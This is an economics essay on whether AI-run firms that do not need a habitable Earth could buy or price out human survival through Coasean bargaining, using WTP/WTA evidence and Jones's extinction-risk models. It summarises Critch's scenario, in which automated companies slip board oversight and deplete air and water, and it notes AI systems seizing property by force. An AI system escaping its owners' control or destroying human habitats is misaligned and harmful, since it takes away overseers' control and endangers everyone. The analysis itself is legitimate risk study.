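# Would a much richer AI economy buy out or price out a habitable Earth? Coasean bargaining under extreme inequality

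## Coase's result and why wealth matters to it

Coasean bargaining settles a conflict over a resource through private deals among the people it affects, without a regulator choosing the outcome. It is named after the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that if the law makes clear who holds which rights, and if striking a deal costs nothing, the parties to a harm will bargain to an efficient result whichever side the law favours. The article's examples are small conflicts, such as cattle straying into a neighbour's crops, a confectioner's machinery beside a doctor's consulting room, and a wall that makes the chimneys next door smoke.

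The same reasoning can be applied to a much larger conflict. Suppose that firms run by AI systems come to trade mostly with one another, and that they would profit from some activity that ends habitability, meaning the physical conditions humans need to live on Earth: tolerable temperature, breathable air, water, sunlight and land for food. These firms (the AI economy, for short) do not need habitability themselves. Whether bargaining would stop them depends on a condition about wealth in Coase's result, which hardly matters in the cattle example but matters a good deal when one side is vastly richer and the other is bargaining for its life. If we ignored that condition, Coase's result would suggest that there should be some deal that leaves both sides better off with the planet intact, because people value staying alive more than almost anything else.

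### The rancher and the farmer

An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to someone who has no part in the decision. In 1960 the usual remedies for a harmful externality, such as factory smoke, were to make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep factories out of the district. Coase objected that these remedies consider only the harm the factory does to its neighbours. Cleaning the air also harms the factory by reducing its output, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. By Coase's reasoning, we have to count the AI economy's lost profit as a harm too and weigh it against humanity's loss.

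Coase's main example has a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. The crop sells for $1 a ton, a fence would cost $9 a year, and the damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

In the first case, the law makes the rancher liable for the damage, so a third steer adds $3 to his bill. He does without that steer if it would earn him $2, but if it would earn him $5, he keeps it, pays the farmer $3 and comes out $2 ahead. With four steers the damage would reach $10, so he would rather pay $9 for the fence.

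Now suppose the rancher owes nothing. The farmer bears the loss, but she can pay him to keep fewer cattle. She would pay up to $3 to cut the herd from three to two, because the crop this saves is worth $3 to her. If the third steer earns the rancher $2, any payment between $2 and $3 leaves them both better off, and he gives up the steer. If it earns him $5, she won't offer enough, and he keeps it. So the herd is the same size under either law, and the law changes only which of the two ends up richer. Coase's explanation is that keeping the steer costs the rancher $3 either way, whether he pays it in damages or turns it down from the farmer.

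In one variation in the article, the farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, for a profit of $2. The rancher is liable for the damage his herd does to that crop, which is now $3 a year. He would pay anything under $3 for her to stop planting, and she would accept anything over $2. They make a deal and she stops farming, even though the law was on her side. She accepts so little because she gives up only $2 of profit and can put her labour to some other use, whereas people who sold a habitable Earth would need somewhere else to live.

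The example depends on two conditions. First, somebody must have a property right, the legal power to decide how a resource is used and to sell that power, because nobody can buy a right that has no owner. Second, there must be no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Coase called the second assumption "very unrealistic" and spent most of the article on what happens without it.

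Some recent writers think AI will make the assumption of costless bargaining less unrealistic. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect software agents to search, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost, though they warn that markets of such agents may still reach poor outcomes, particularly when there are externalities. The costless case is therefore a reasonable place to start. It is also the case most favourable to bargaining, so cheaper negotiation will not remove any problem that wealth causes there.

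### Two claims and their conditions

George Stigler, a colleague of Coase's at Chicago, and not Coase himself, called the result a theorem in a 1966 textbook, and economists have argued ever since about what the theorem is. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the dispute, separates two claims. The efficiency claim is that costless bargaining leaves no further deal that would benefit both sides. The invariance claim is that resources end up in the same use whoever first held the right.

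It is easy to run these together, because in the rancher's case both are true. They come apart once "efficient" has a definition. Most economists now use Pareto efficiency: an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. That is a weak test. A man starving beside a full granary may be in a Pareto-efficient situation, provided that he has nothing the owner would take in exchange for grain. Many different outcomes can pass the test at once, and the efficiency claim is only that the parties will arrive at one of them. (Coase's own standard was the value of production, which sounds firmer, but it depends on prices, and prices depend partly on who has money to spend.)

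Medema restates the theorem's two claims separately. If the parties are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources will go to an efficient use no matter how the law first distributes the rights. For that use to be the same under every distribution, two more conditions must hold. People's preferences must have a mathematical form that Medema calls "uniformly affine", and the expression of subjective values must not be "wealth-constrained", meaning that people must own enough to make offers that reflect how much they care.

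The mathematical form is less forbidding than its name. Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, asked when the efficient amount of a shared good does not depend on who has the money. They proved that, under some simple regularity conditions, it happens only when each person's utility can take the form

Uᵢ = A(Y)·Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y)

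Here Y is the shared good, Xᵢ is person i's private consumption, measured in money, and Bᵢ is the value that person places on Y for its own sake. The B terms can differ between people, but A must be the same for everyone, so that an extra dollar adds as much to a rich person's utility as to a poor person's. The sum of all utilities is then A(Y) times the total amount of money, plus the sum of the B terms. This sum doesn't depend on who holds the money, so the best level of Y is the same for any distribution.

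Now let Y be habitability, equal to 1 if it lasts and 0 if it ends. To an AI firm that does not need habitability, a dollar is worth about as much at 0 as at 1. But a dollar is worth nothing at 0 to a person who would be dead. That person could not leave the money to their children either, because the children would also die. So unless people had somewhere else to go, no single A could fit both sides, and the condition for invariance fails regardless of how wealth is distributed.

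### Why a deal over profits is different

The other condition concerns wealth. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a party would give up to obtain or keep something it has no right to, and it cannot exceed what the party owns. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a party would take to give up something it does have a right to, and it has no upper limit. A wealth effect is a change in either amount caused by being richer or poorer.

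When two businesses bargain, each values a right the same whether it is buying or selling it. Saving three tons of crop is worth $3 to the farmer whether she pays to have the cattle removed or is paid to let them stay. As Medema points out, parties who bargain over wealth can borrow when transacting is costless, because a worthwhile deal brings in more than it costs. Even a farmer with no money can therefore borrow $3 to save her crop, then sell the crop and repay the loan.

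When survival is at stake, the outcome can depend on who owns a resource at the start. *Efficiency* (2010), a post on economist Steve Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, gives an example. Bill Gates is crossing a desert with a bottle of water that he values at $10,000 because he is so rich. He meets Fred, who is dying of thirst and has only $100. If Gates owns the water, he keeps it, because Fred can offer at most $100. If Fred owns it, he keeps it, because he won't sell for less than $50,000 and Gates won't pay that much. Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, since even without transaction costs neither man can propose a trade that the other would accept. The efficiency claim therefore holds, but the invariance claim fails because whether Fred lives depends on who had the bottle to begin with.

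A reader of the post objected that Fred can offer more than $100, since he could promise Gates a lifetime of labour. This raises Fred's WTP but doesn't remove the ceiling, because a lender or employer can only collect on what Fred will later earn, and his life may be worth far more to him than that.

Fred's two numbers would differ even if he were perfectly rational, because he would still have only $100. People do often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay for the same thing, which economists call the endowment effect, but Medema's rationality condition excludes it.

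In ordinary policy, this is not much of a worry. The post's other example is a $10 million guard rail that would save one life in a town of a million people. Each resident would contribute $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of being the person saved. These stakes are small relative to anyone's income, and Landsburg argues that WTP and WTA are nearly equal whenever that is true. Coase similarly came to dismiss wealth effects as normally too small to matter. Medema replies that a theorem has to hold in more than the normal case. Habitability is also very far from the normal case.

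Defenders of invariance have a better argument, which Medema accepts within its limits. If rights are complete, nobody can take one away without paying full compensation, so a change in the law leaves everyone's wealth unchanged and has no wealth effect. But this argument applies only to changes in rights that people already hold, not to the first assignment of a right. The habitability right, the legal power to decide whether to keep the conditions that make Earth habitable or use them up, is still largely unassigned.

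*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) describes personal AI agents that would negotiate over diesel fumes street by street. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about most of this but concedes that even with low transaction costs, it still matters who holds the rights at the start. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory just because the farmer needs cash now. Krier would also keep catastrophic risks out of the bargaining and leave them to the state.

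### How an economy could end habitability without meaning to

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which companies ruin the planet without anyone intending it. Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers, and eventually form what Critch calls a "production web" that can run without any outside company. The web replaces its human workers on generous terms, and for a while people benefit because goods become very cheap.

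Low prices are part of the problem, because regulators who judge companies by what consumers pay cannot easily show that anyone has been harmed. Once the companies replace human currencies with faster digital ones, auditors also lose the paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies' aims do not include keeping humans alive, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep producing, and the farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen that people need and machines do not gradually run down until humans can no longer survive.

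Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. The common cause is competitive pressure to produce, so correcting or shutting down any one company would not be enough. This is a scenario with no model or data behind it, and a reader can doubt several of its steps, such as governments falling so far behind. But it does not require malice or a single decision to end habitability, because each company uses some land and water for ordinary commercial reasons.

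The depletion is an externality, a harm to people that companies don't count in their accounts. If people owned the oxygen, a company that wanted to use it up would have to pay the price they asked. If companies were free to take it, people could still offer them money to leave it alone, as the farmer did with the rancher. How much each side could offer depends on who the parties are and what they own.

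## Identify the parties and what each owns

The statement that humans are poorer than AI firms could describe three quite different worlds, depending on who owns the firms.

| Who owns the AI firms | Rich side of the bargain | Poor side | Does the rich side need habitability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people | Those owners | Everyone else | Yes, for themselves |
| Most people, through shares | The shareholders | Mostly the same people | Yes |
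| AI systems, or nobody | The AI systems | All humans | No |

Only the last row describes an AI economy that doesn't need a habitable Earth. In the other two rows, the firms' profits belong to people who need breathable air, which changes what the firms' side would want from a bargain.

### When people own the firms

Suppose ten thousand people own nearly all the AI firms. They would die too if habitability ended, unless they had a replacement habitat, which is another place or form of life support that humans would accept in exchange for Earth. A sealed settlement for ten thousand people would take far less work to build than one for eight billion. So the owners' need for a habitable Earth protects everyone else only until the owners have built such a settlement. It also protects the air better than farmland or fresh water, because the owners can't keep the open air breathable for themselves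 alone, but they could set aside enough farmland and fresh water for ten thousand people and let their firms use the rest.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) study economies in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. They point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the profits. Who collects them matters a great deal for habitability, though, because foreigners need breathable air and AI systems don't.

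If most people own shares, the two sides of the bargain are largely the same people. For example, a firm might earn $8 billion by using up water worth $24 billion to the world's 8 billion people, or $3 each. If everyone held an equal stake in the firm, each person would gain $1 and lose $3, so the shareholders would vote against the plan. If only one person in ten held an equal stake, each shareholder would gain $10 and lose $3, so they would vote for it. They would vote against it if more than a third of the population held equal stakes. Wide ownership therefore partly replaces the bargaining Coase relied on, because the people who profit from the harm also suffer it. This assumes that shareholders decide what the firm does.

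### The shareholder objection

The automated companies that ruin the planet in Critch's story started out with human boards and shareholders. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a company that serves its shareholders can automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. Competition explains why it would produce and save a great deal, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching its owners. If oxygen ran short, an AI system that served those owners would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story don't do what their owners want. On this view, the disaster comes from a familiar failure to control AI, and competition adds little to it.

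Critch replied that serving one's owners is a matter of degree. At first, an automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It may warn that its decisions will then drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never agree to slow down together, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. Christiano didn't accept this defence, and considered an executive that keeps its board content from day to day while moving towards the board's death a textbook case of a system that fails its owners.

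In Coase's terms, Critch's reply depends on transaction costs. All the boards would prefer that they all slow down, so without these costs they would sign a contract to do so. Another commenter asked why the automated executives, who should be good negotiators, wouldn't arrange that contract themselves. So without transaction costs, Christiano seems right to object that competition alone would not lead firms to destroy what their owners need to live, as long as the owners control the firms.

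The outcome is harder to predict with real transaction costs. One commenter argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that they are few enough to reach a deal and have strong reason to avoid their own deaths. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from a race in which two or more cultures each give up control of their technology step by step.

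Shareholders can also lose out even when the board keeps control. Drexler, in the comment *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear*, distinguishes the value of a company's shares from the good of the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. A manager told to maximise the share price will do both. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit despite governance structures meant to prevent it. If that is right, human ownership protects habitability less than the simple vote over the water suggests.

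### Two economies on one planet

Human owners are no longer parties to the bargain if AI systems come to control property themselves. Growiec and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. AI systems might gain legal personhood or the right to sign agreements for their parent companies. They might also act through human front men, or illegally. Managers could hand over control willingly because it helps them win market share, or AI systems could take it by force.

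Growiec and colleagues call the result a dual economy. Humans and AI systems each own physical capital, such as machines, computers and robots, and both keep accumulating more. As long as the AI systems respect property rights, no human loses anything they own. Growiec and colleagues still expect the human share of capital to shrink towards zero, because the AI economy booms while the human one is fairly stagnant. Inequality among humans might even fall. But they warn that, because the planet is finite, the two economies may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. In such a conflict, AI systems might seize human property.

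The paper asserts that the human share will shrink but doesn't derive this. The claim seems to depend on people running their machines with their own minds and simple AI tools, but they might do better by renting the machines out. In the paper's model, once AI can do all the essential work, the share of income going to owners of physical capital approaches 100%. AI software can spread to any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. People who rented their computers to the AI economy would collect some of that income.

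### How the human share could shrink anyway

Suppose that human owners do earn the same return as AI firms. Their share can still fall, because people have to live on something. Let H be human wealth, A the wealth of AI firms with no human owners, and r the yearly return on both. Humans consume a fraction c of their wealth each year, and the AI firms reinvest everything. Then

dH/dt = (r − c)H and dA/dt = rA

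H/A = (H₀/A₀) · e^(−ct)

where H₀ and A₀ are the amounts at the start. The return cancels out, so the ratio falls at the same speed in a booming economy as in a sluggish one. To illustrate, let c be 3%, and let humans start with nine times as much wealth as the AI firms. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Years | Human wealth for each $1 of AI wealth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 | 90% |
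| 50 | $2.01 | 67% |
| 73 | $1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | $0.45 | 31% |
| 150 | $0.10 | 9% |
| 200 | $0.02 | 2% |

In this table, nobody has taken anything from anyone, and people may be getting much richer. With a return of 10% a year, they would own about 1,100 times as much after a century. They would be poor only compared with the AI firms, which matters when both want the same land.

The decline would be faster if AI firms earned a higher return, since any gap between the returns adds to c. With a gap of five percentage points, the two sides would be equal after 27 years instead of 73. Such a gap is plausible if only very large investors can make the best investments.

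Wages would slow this for as long as people earned them, because they could spend their pay and leave their capital alone. People might also consume a smaller fraction of their wealth as they got richer, which would slow it too. Suppose they kept their yearly spending at its starting level and the return was 10%. Setting aside 30% of their original wealth would pay for that spending forever, and the other 70% would grow as fast as the AI firms' wealth. The ratio would then settle at 6.3 to 1.

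In reply to Critch, Christiano made a similar point. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. With a constant return, the fall is smaller, about 31%. The decline is slow because 5% of income is a very small fraction of wealth.

Taxes could stop the decline before humans lost nearly everything. If AI firms paid 1% of their wealth to humans each year, and humans consumed 3% of theirs, the human share would level off at one third, which is the tax rate divided by the consumption rate. But someone would have to be able to collect that tax from firms much richer than the government.

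So if people start out with most of the capital, earn a fair return on it and live modestly, they would take generations to become poor relative to the AI economy, and might never do so. But this result describes humanity's total wealth. A person with no capital has nothing to reinvest, and a small minority owns most capital today.

### Who owns AI capital now

Economists often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated. When Cameron criticised plans for public funds in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching their first public share offerings, so most people could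 not yet simply buy a stake in either. For now, the world is closest to the case in which a few people own the firms.

Several proposals would spread this ownership. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 plan by Garman that would make large firms transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), announced a bill that would give the American public half of the country's largest AI companies through a state-owned investment fund, like those of Norway and Alaska. According to Fortune (2026), the bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and Sanders expects a 5% dividend to pay every American about $1,000 a year, which implies roughly $20,000 of capital per person. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans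 back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of Americans support making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund.

The companies have offered less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that every leading AI company give 5% to such a fund, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical blog post that draws on the *Financial Times*. At the values and dividend that Sanders assumes, that would pay each American about $100 a year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which The Decoder reports would invest in the broader economy as well as in AI companies. That may be the better design if hardware ends up earning most of the income, since a stake in AI developers alone could miss income from data centres and robots that others own.

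### What spreading the capital would change

All of these plans move wealth from some humans to others without raising humanity's total. They could spread ownership from a few people to many, which would give far more people a say in what the firms do. But a fund for Americans would leave out about 96% of the world's people.

They could even speed up the decline relative to firms that no human owns, because rich owners tend to reinvest most of their returns, whereas a family that receives $1,000 may well spend it. If all human wealth sat in funds that paid out 5% a year, and people spent the whole amount, c would be 5% and the AI firms in the illustration above would catch up after 44 years. Reinvesting part of the dividend would reduce this problem, so it hardly justifies leaving most people with nothing.

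The plans also differ in how much control they give people, and Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them on this basis in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives people control only through their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a firm moves. Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares, which can come with voting rights. Citizens would have the most control if they owned actual equipment fitted with a switch to shut it down. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is rough, because a fund that votes as one large shareholder may achieve more than millions of people who each hold a few shares.

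They also describe a common worry that a state may stop paying a basic income once it no longer needs people's work. They think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose work they don't need, especially the elderly.

For a bargain over habitability, control may matter more than income. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell their universal basic capital, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again. Trammell and Ho note that a government might likewise stop people from borrowing against a future basic income. Both rules would protect people who were short of money from giving up their capital or future income. They would also lower people's willingness to pay for a habitable Earth, because people could offer only their cash savings, not their shares or future payments. Shareholders with votes could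 tell the firm to leave the air and water alone without paying it anything, but only in firms that humans own. If an AI system owned the firm, people would need either a right to habitability or enough money to buy it.

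## Estimate what humans would accept and what they could pay

A simple model of one person gives the most she could pay to keep the Earth habitable (her willingness to pay, or WTP) and the least she would accept to give that up (her willingness to accept, or WTA).

### One person's price for staying alive

Let w be a person's wealth, including what she could borrow against her future pay. Let s be the wealth she needs for food, shelter and other necessities for the rest of her life. If she is alive with wealth x, her utility is u(x), which is positive if she would rather live than die. If she is dead, her utility is 0 no matter what she owns.

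Suppose that AI firms hold the right, so that she will die unless she pays them. She would give up almost anything, but if she keeps less than s she will die anyway. So

WTP ≤ w − s

To save her life, a person can offer at most her wealth minus the cost of her necessities. She would offer all of that if she preferred life at bare subsistence to death, and less if she didn't. If she has $300,000 and her necessities cost $100,000, her limit is $200,000. A neighbour with the same needs but only $100,000 can offer nothing, although he would lose his life too. If food prices rose until her necessities cost $150,000, her limit would fall to $150,000, even though she wanted to live just as much as before.

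Now suppose that she holds the right. Her WTA is the payment that would make her as well off without habitability as with it:

(utility of being dead with wealth w + WTA) = u(w)

The left side is 0 for every payment and the right side is positive, so no payment solves the equation. She refuses every offer because she couldn't spend the money. People often call such a WTA infinite, although the value she places on her life, u(w), is finite.

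### What a replacement habitat would change

Suppose someone sells places in a replacement habitat for C per person, and she would like living there exactly as much as living on Earth. She would then sell her right for C, because she could buy the replacement and still have w left. Her WTP changes as well. If she can afford the replacement, she won't pay more than C to keep Earth. If she can't, losing Earth still means death, and her limit is w − s as before. With the same $300,000 of wealth and $100,000 of necessities, the amounts are:

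| Cost of the replacement | Most she would pay to keep Earth | Least she would accept to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
| None exists | $200,000 | No amount is enough |

If humans could afford a replacement, they would therefore value habitability at about the same amount whether they were buying or selling it, as the farmer does her crop.

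A worse habitat would cost the buyer more. Let r(x) be her utility from living there with wealth x. Her WTA then has to satisfy

r(w + WTA − C) = u(w)

This has a solution only if enough money could make life in the habitat as good as the life she has now. That may be possible in a large sealed city with parks and a million inhabitants, but it may not be in a bunker, however luxurious, and then she would again refuse every offer.

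*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) explains the general rule that the economist Michael Hanemann worked out in 1991. For a good that people want more of as they get richer, the gap between WTA and WTP can be anything from zero to infinity. Its size depends on the good's income elasticity (how strongly demand rises with income) divided by its elasticity of substitution (how easily other things can take its place). If nothing can take the good's place, the gap has no limit, even for a perfectly rational person.

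Shogren and colleagues tested this on 142 students at Iowa State University. In one auction, some students had a small piece of candy and bid to swap it for a full-size bar, while others had the bar and asked for money to trade down. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, so students had no reason to bid anything other than their true value. In the first round, the average WTP was 40 cents and the average WTA was 51 cents. By the fifth round they were 39 and 37 cents, close to the difference in shop price between the two candies.

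The students also traded a risk of food poisoning. Some had an ordinary lunch and could pay to swap it for one with only a 1 in 100 million chance of illness. Others had the safer lunch and could ask for money to swap it for the ordinary one. They all had to eat the lunch they ended up with before leaving with their money. For *Campylobacter*, a common bacterium, the average WTP was 60 cents and the average WTA $5.06 in the first round. In the last four of the twenty rounds, after the researchers had explained the odds and the symptoms, the averages were 86 cents and $3.03.

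The gap lasted where the students had no close substitute, as Hanemann's rule predicts, but not for candy. If people overvalued things simply because they owned them, it should have lasted for candy too. The stakes were only a few dollars and a possible stomach upset, so the result supports the rule but doesn't show how large the gap would be for Earth.

### What other experiments have measured

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from coffee mugs to nuclear waste sites. In its main sample of 201 experiments, willingness to accept (WTA) was on average 7.17 times willingness to pay (WTP). The median ratio was 2.6, so a minority of very high ratios pulls the average up.

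| Type of good | Experiments | Average WTA divided by average WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 46 | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.10 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 39 | 1.95 |

Habitability is both a public good and a matter of health and safety, so it belongs with the goods that have the highest ratios.

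Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference in ratios between real and hypothetical trades, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from people naming unrealistic figures when no real money is involved. Ratios were lower among students than among the general public, so the gap isn't peculiar to students. Ratios were higher when the experiment gave people a reason to answer honestly.

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods. Their overall ratio was lower, at 3.28, and their ratio for environmental goods was 6.23. Contrary to the earlier review, they found smaller gaps in experiments that rewarded honest answers. The gap was also smaller in recent studies and among people with practice in valuing the good. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept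 for Public Goods*, a study of wetlands in northern Quebec, likewise suggests that the design of past experiments explains part of the large ratios for public goods. So a ratio of 10 is probably too high for the typical public good, but practice would not narrow the gap for a habitable planet, because nobody would have any practice in selling one.

None of these ratios can be scaled up to Earth. The average WTP in the 1999 review was $175 in 1983 prices, which would not have ruined anyone. The averages also leave out many people who refused to sell, and their answers would matter most in a sale of Earth. Horowitz and McConnell excluded a national survey on safety because 81% of its respondents would not accept any price, and two of the studies they kept had already dropped such refusals.

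### Selling a small risk

People who would never sell their lives still accept small risks of death for money, for example by taking dangerous jobs for higher pay. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million, a typical American figure. At that rate, a person would want roughly $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of death.

This suggests that AI firms could get round people's refusal to give up habitability outright by buying a 1% chance of ending it, then another 1%, and so on. Each purchase would have a finite price. Whether the purchases could add up to near-certain destruction depends on how much people still gain from extra money as they get richer.

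Suppose AI firms offer a person a payment m in return for a probability p of death. She agrees if

(1 − p) · u(w + m) ≥ u(w)

so the largest risk she will take is

p = 1 − u(w)/u(w + m), or 1 − u(before)/u(after)

If her utility can never rise above some ceiling ū, this risk is always less than 1 − u(w)/ū, however large the payment.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses utility functions that make it possible to put a number on this limit. They have a parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2, his function is

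u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the US average, about $40,000 a year. He chose the 7 to fit the $10 million figure, which works out at about $250,000 for each remaining year of life, or six times a year's consumption. An average American therefore has a utility of 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. She would sell a 1% risk for about $2,600 a year for life. But she wouldn't accept a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%, for any amount of money.

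Selling the risk in small steps doesn't get round this limit, as long as she keeps the payments. Suppose each payment raises her consumption permanently, from c₀ to c₁, then to c₂ and so on. If she takes the largest acceptable risk each time, her chance of surviving a step is her utility before it divided by her utility after it. To survive the whole series she must survive every step, so these chances multiply:

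u(c₀)/u(c₁) × u(c₁)/u(c₂) × … × u(cₙ₋₁)/u(cₙ) = u(c₀)/u(cₙ)

The intermediate terms cancel, so her total risk is 1 − u(c₀)/u(cₙ), the same risk she would have accepted in a single sale that took her from c₀ to cₙ.

| Consumption, as a multiple of the start | Risk accepted at this step | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| From 2 to 4 | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| From 4 to 8 | 1.8% | 12.7% |
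| From 8 to unlimited | 1.8% | 14.3% |

She becomes harder to buy from as she gets richer, because she has more to lose and less to gain. Once her consumption passes about 14 times its starting level, she won't sell even another 1% at any price. If she bargains for more than the minimum at any step, the total risk will be even smaller.

### Where the limit fails

The terms still cancel if utility is logarithmic, but then there is no ceiling. Jones's version is u(c) = 6 + ln c, which keeps rising as consumption grows. A person with this utility would accept a 50% risk of death to become about 400 times richer. To accept a 90% risk, she would have to become roughly 280 billion trillion times richer, so the AI economy's resources would set a limit even though her preferences don't. That limit might be quite high, since people with this utility would accept a risk of about 70% if the AI economy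 could make them a million times richer.

Economists disagree about the right value of γ. Utility is logarithmic when γ equals 1. Jones finds that case unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He notes that many economists prefer values above 1, which put a ceiling on utility.

Even with a ceiling, the limit holds only if people keep their payments. Suppose a community sells a 1% risk every year and spends the money before the next sale. It is then no richer than before, so it will sell the next 1% at the same price. The chance that Earth is still habitable falls to 37% after 100 years and 5% after 300. A real sale may work more like this, since many people would spend a yearly payment. The same happens if parents save their payments but leave nothing to their children, because each generation starts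 again from the original level of consumption.

People would also accept less money for habitability if its loss were delayed. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and AI firms would end habitability in 35. She can enjoy their money until then. With Jones's function for γ = 2, and no discounting of later years, she would agree if they raised her consumption sevenfold. If they would end it in 34 years, no payment would be enough. Someone who expected to die before habitability ended would sell for very little unless she cared about the people who came after her, and people not yet born could not object.

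### Jones's two models of growth and extinction

Jones used these utility functions to ask how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his models, a planner decides for everyone and there is no bargaining, but since all the people are alike, each of them would accept the same risk as the planner.

In the simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, so another year of growth eventually stops being worth the risk. Jones shows that they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). With logarithmic utility, they would continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and run a total risk of one in three. With γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they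 were 57% richer and had run a 4% risk.

The result depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones describes his figures for it as "completely made up". If the risk is 2%, people should not use the AI at all under any of his utility functions. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption, so a 2% chance of losing everything outweighs the gain from 10% growth.

The other model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, they would have 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year. Jones calculates the largest risk they should take for 10% growth and for infinite consumption. He also considers the case where the AI halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

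| Utility | Total risk at 1% a year | One-time risk for 10% growth | One-time risk for infinite consumption | One-time risk for 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For the one-time risks, the logarithmic row uses γ = 1.01. With exactly logarithmic utility, the 93% becomes 100%. The 7.1% is half the 14.3% limit calculated above because people in this model would get richer even without the AI, so they have more to lose.

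When utility has a ceiling, longer life raises the risk people would accept much more than money does. A rich person gains little from another dollar, but another year of life is worth as much to her as the years she already has. If AI firms wanted people to accept a large risk, they would do better to offer medicine than cash. The effect is stronger if people discount the future less. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk then rises above 90% even for γ = 3 if the AI brings both infinite consumption and longer lives. So the 14.3% limit applies only to payments that don't lengthen life.

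Poorer people would accept larger risks because extra consumption matters more to them. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a 1% risk for about $520 a year, a fifth of the average American's price. Even for unlimited wealth, she would accept at most a 29% risk. AI firms could cheaply buy the right to impose a lot of risk by going to the poor first, if the poor could sell it without everyone else's consent.

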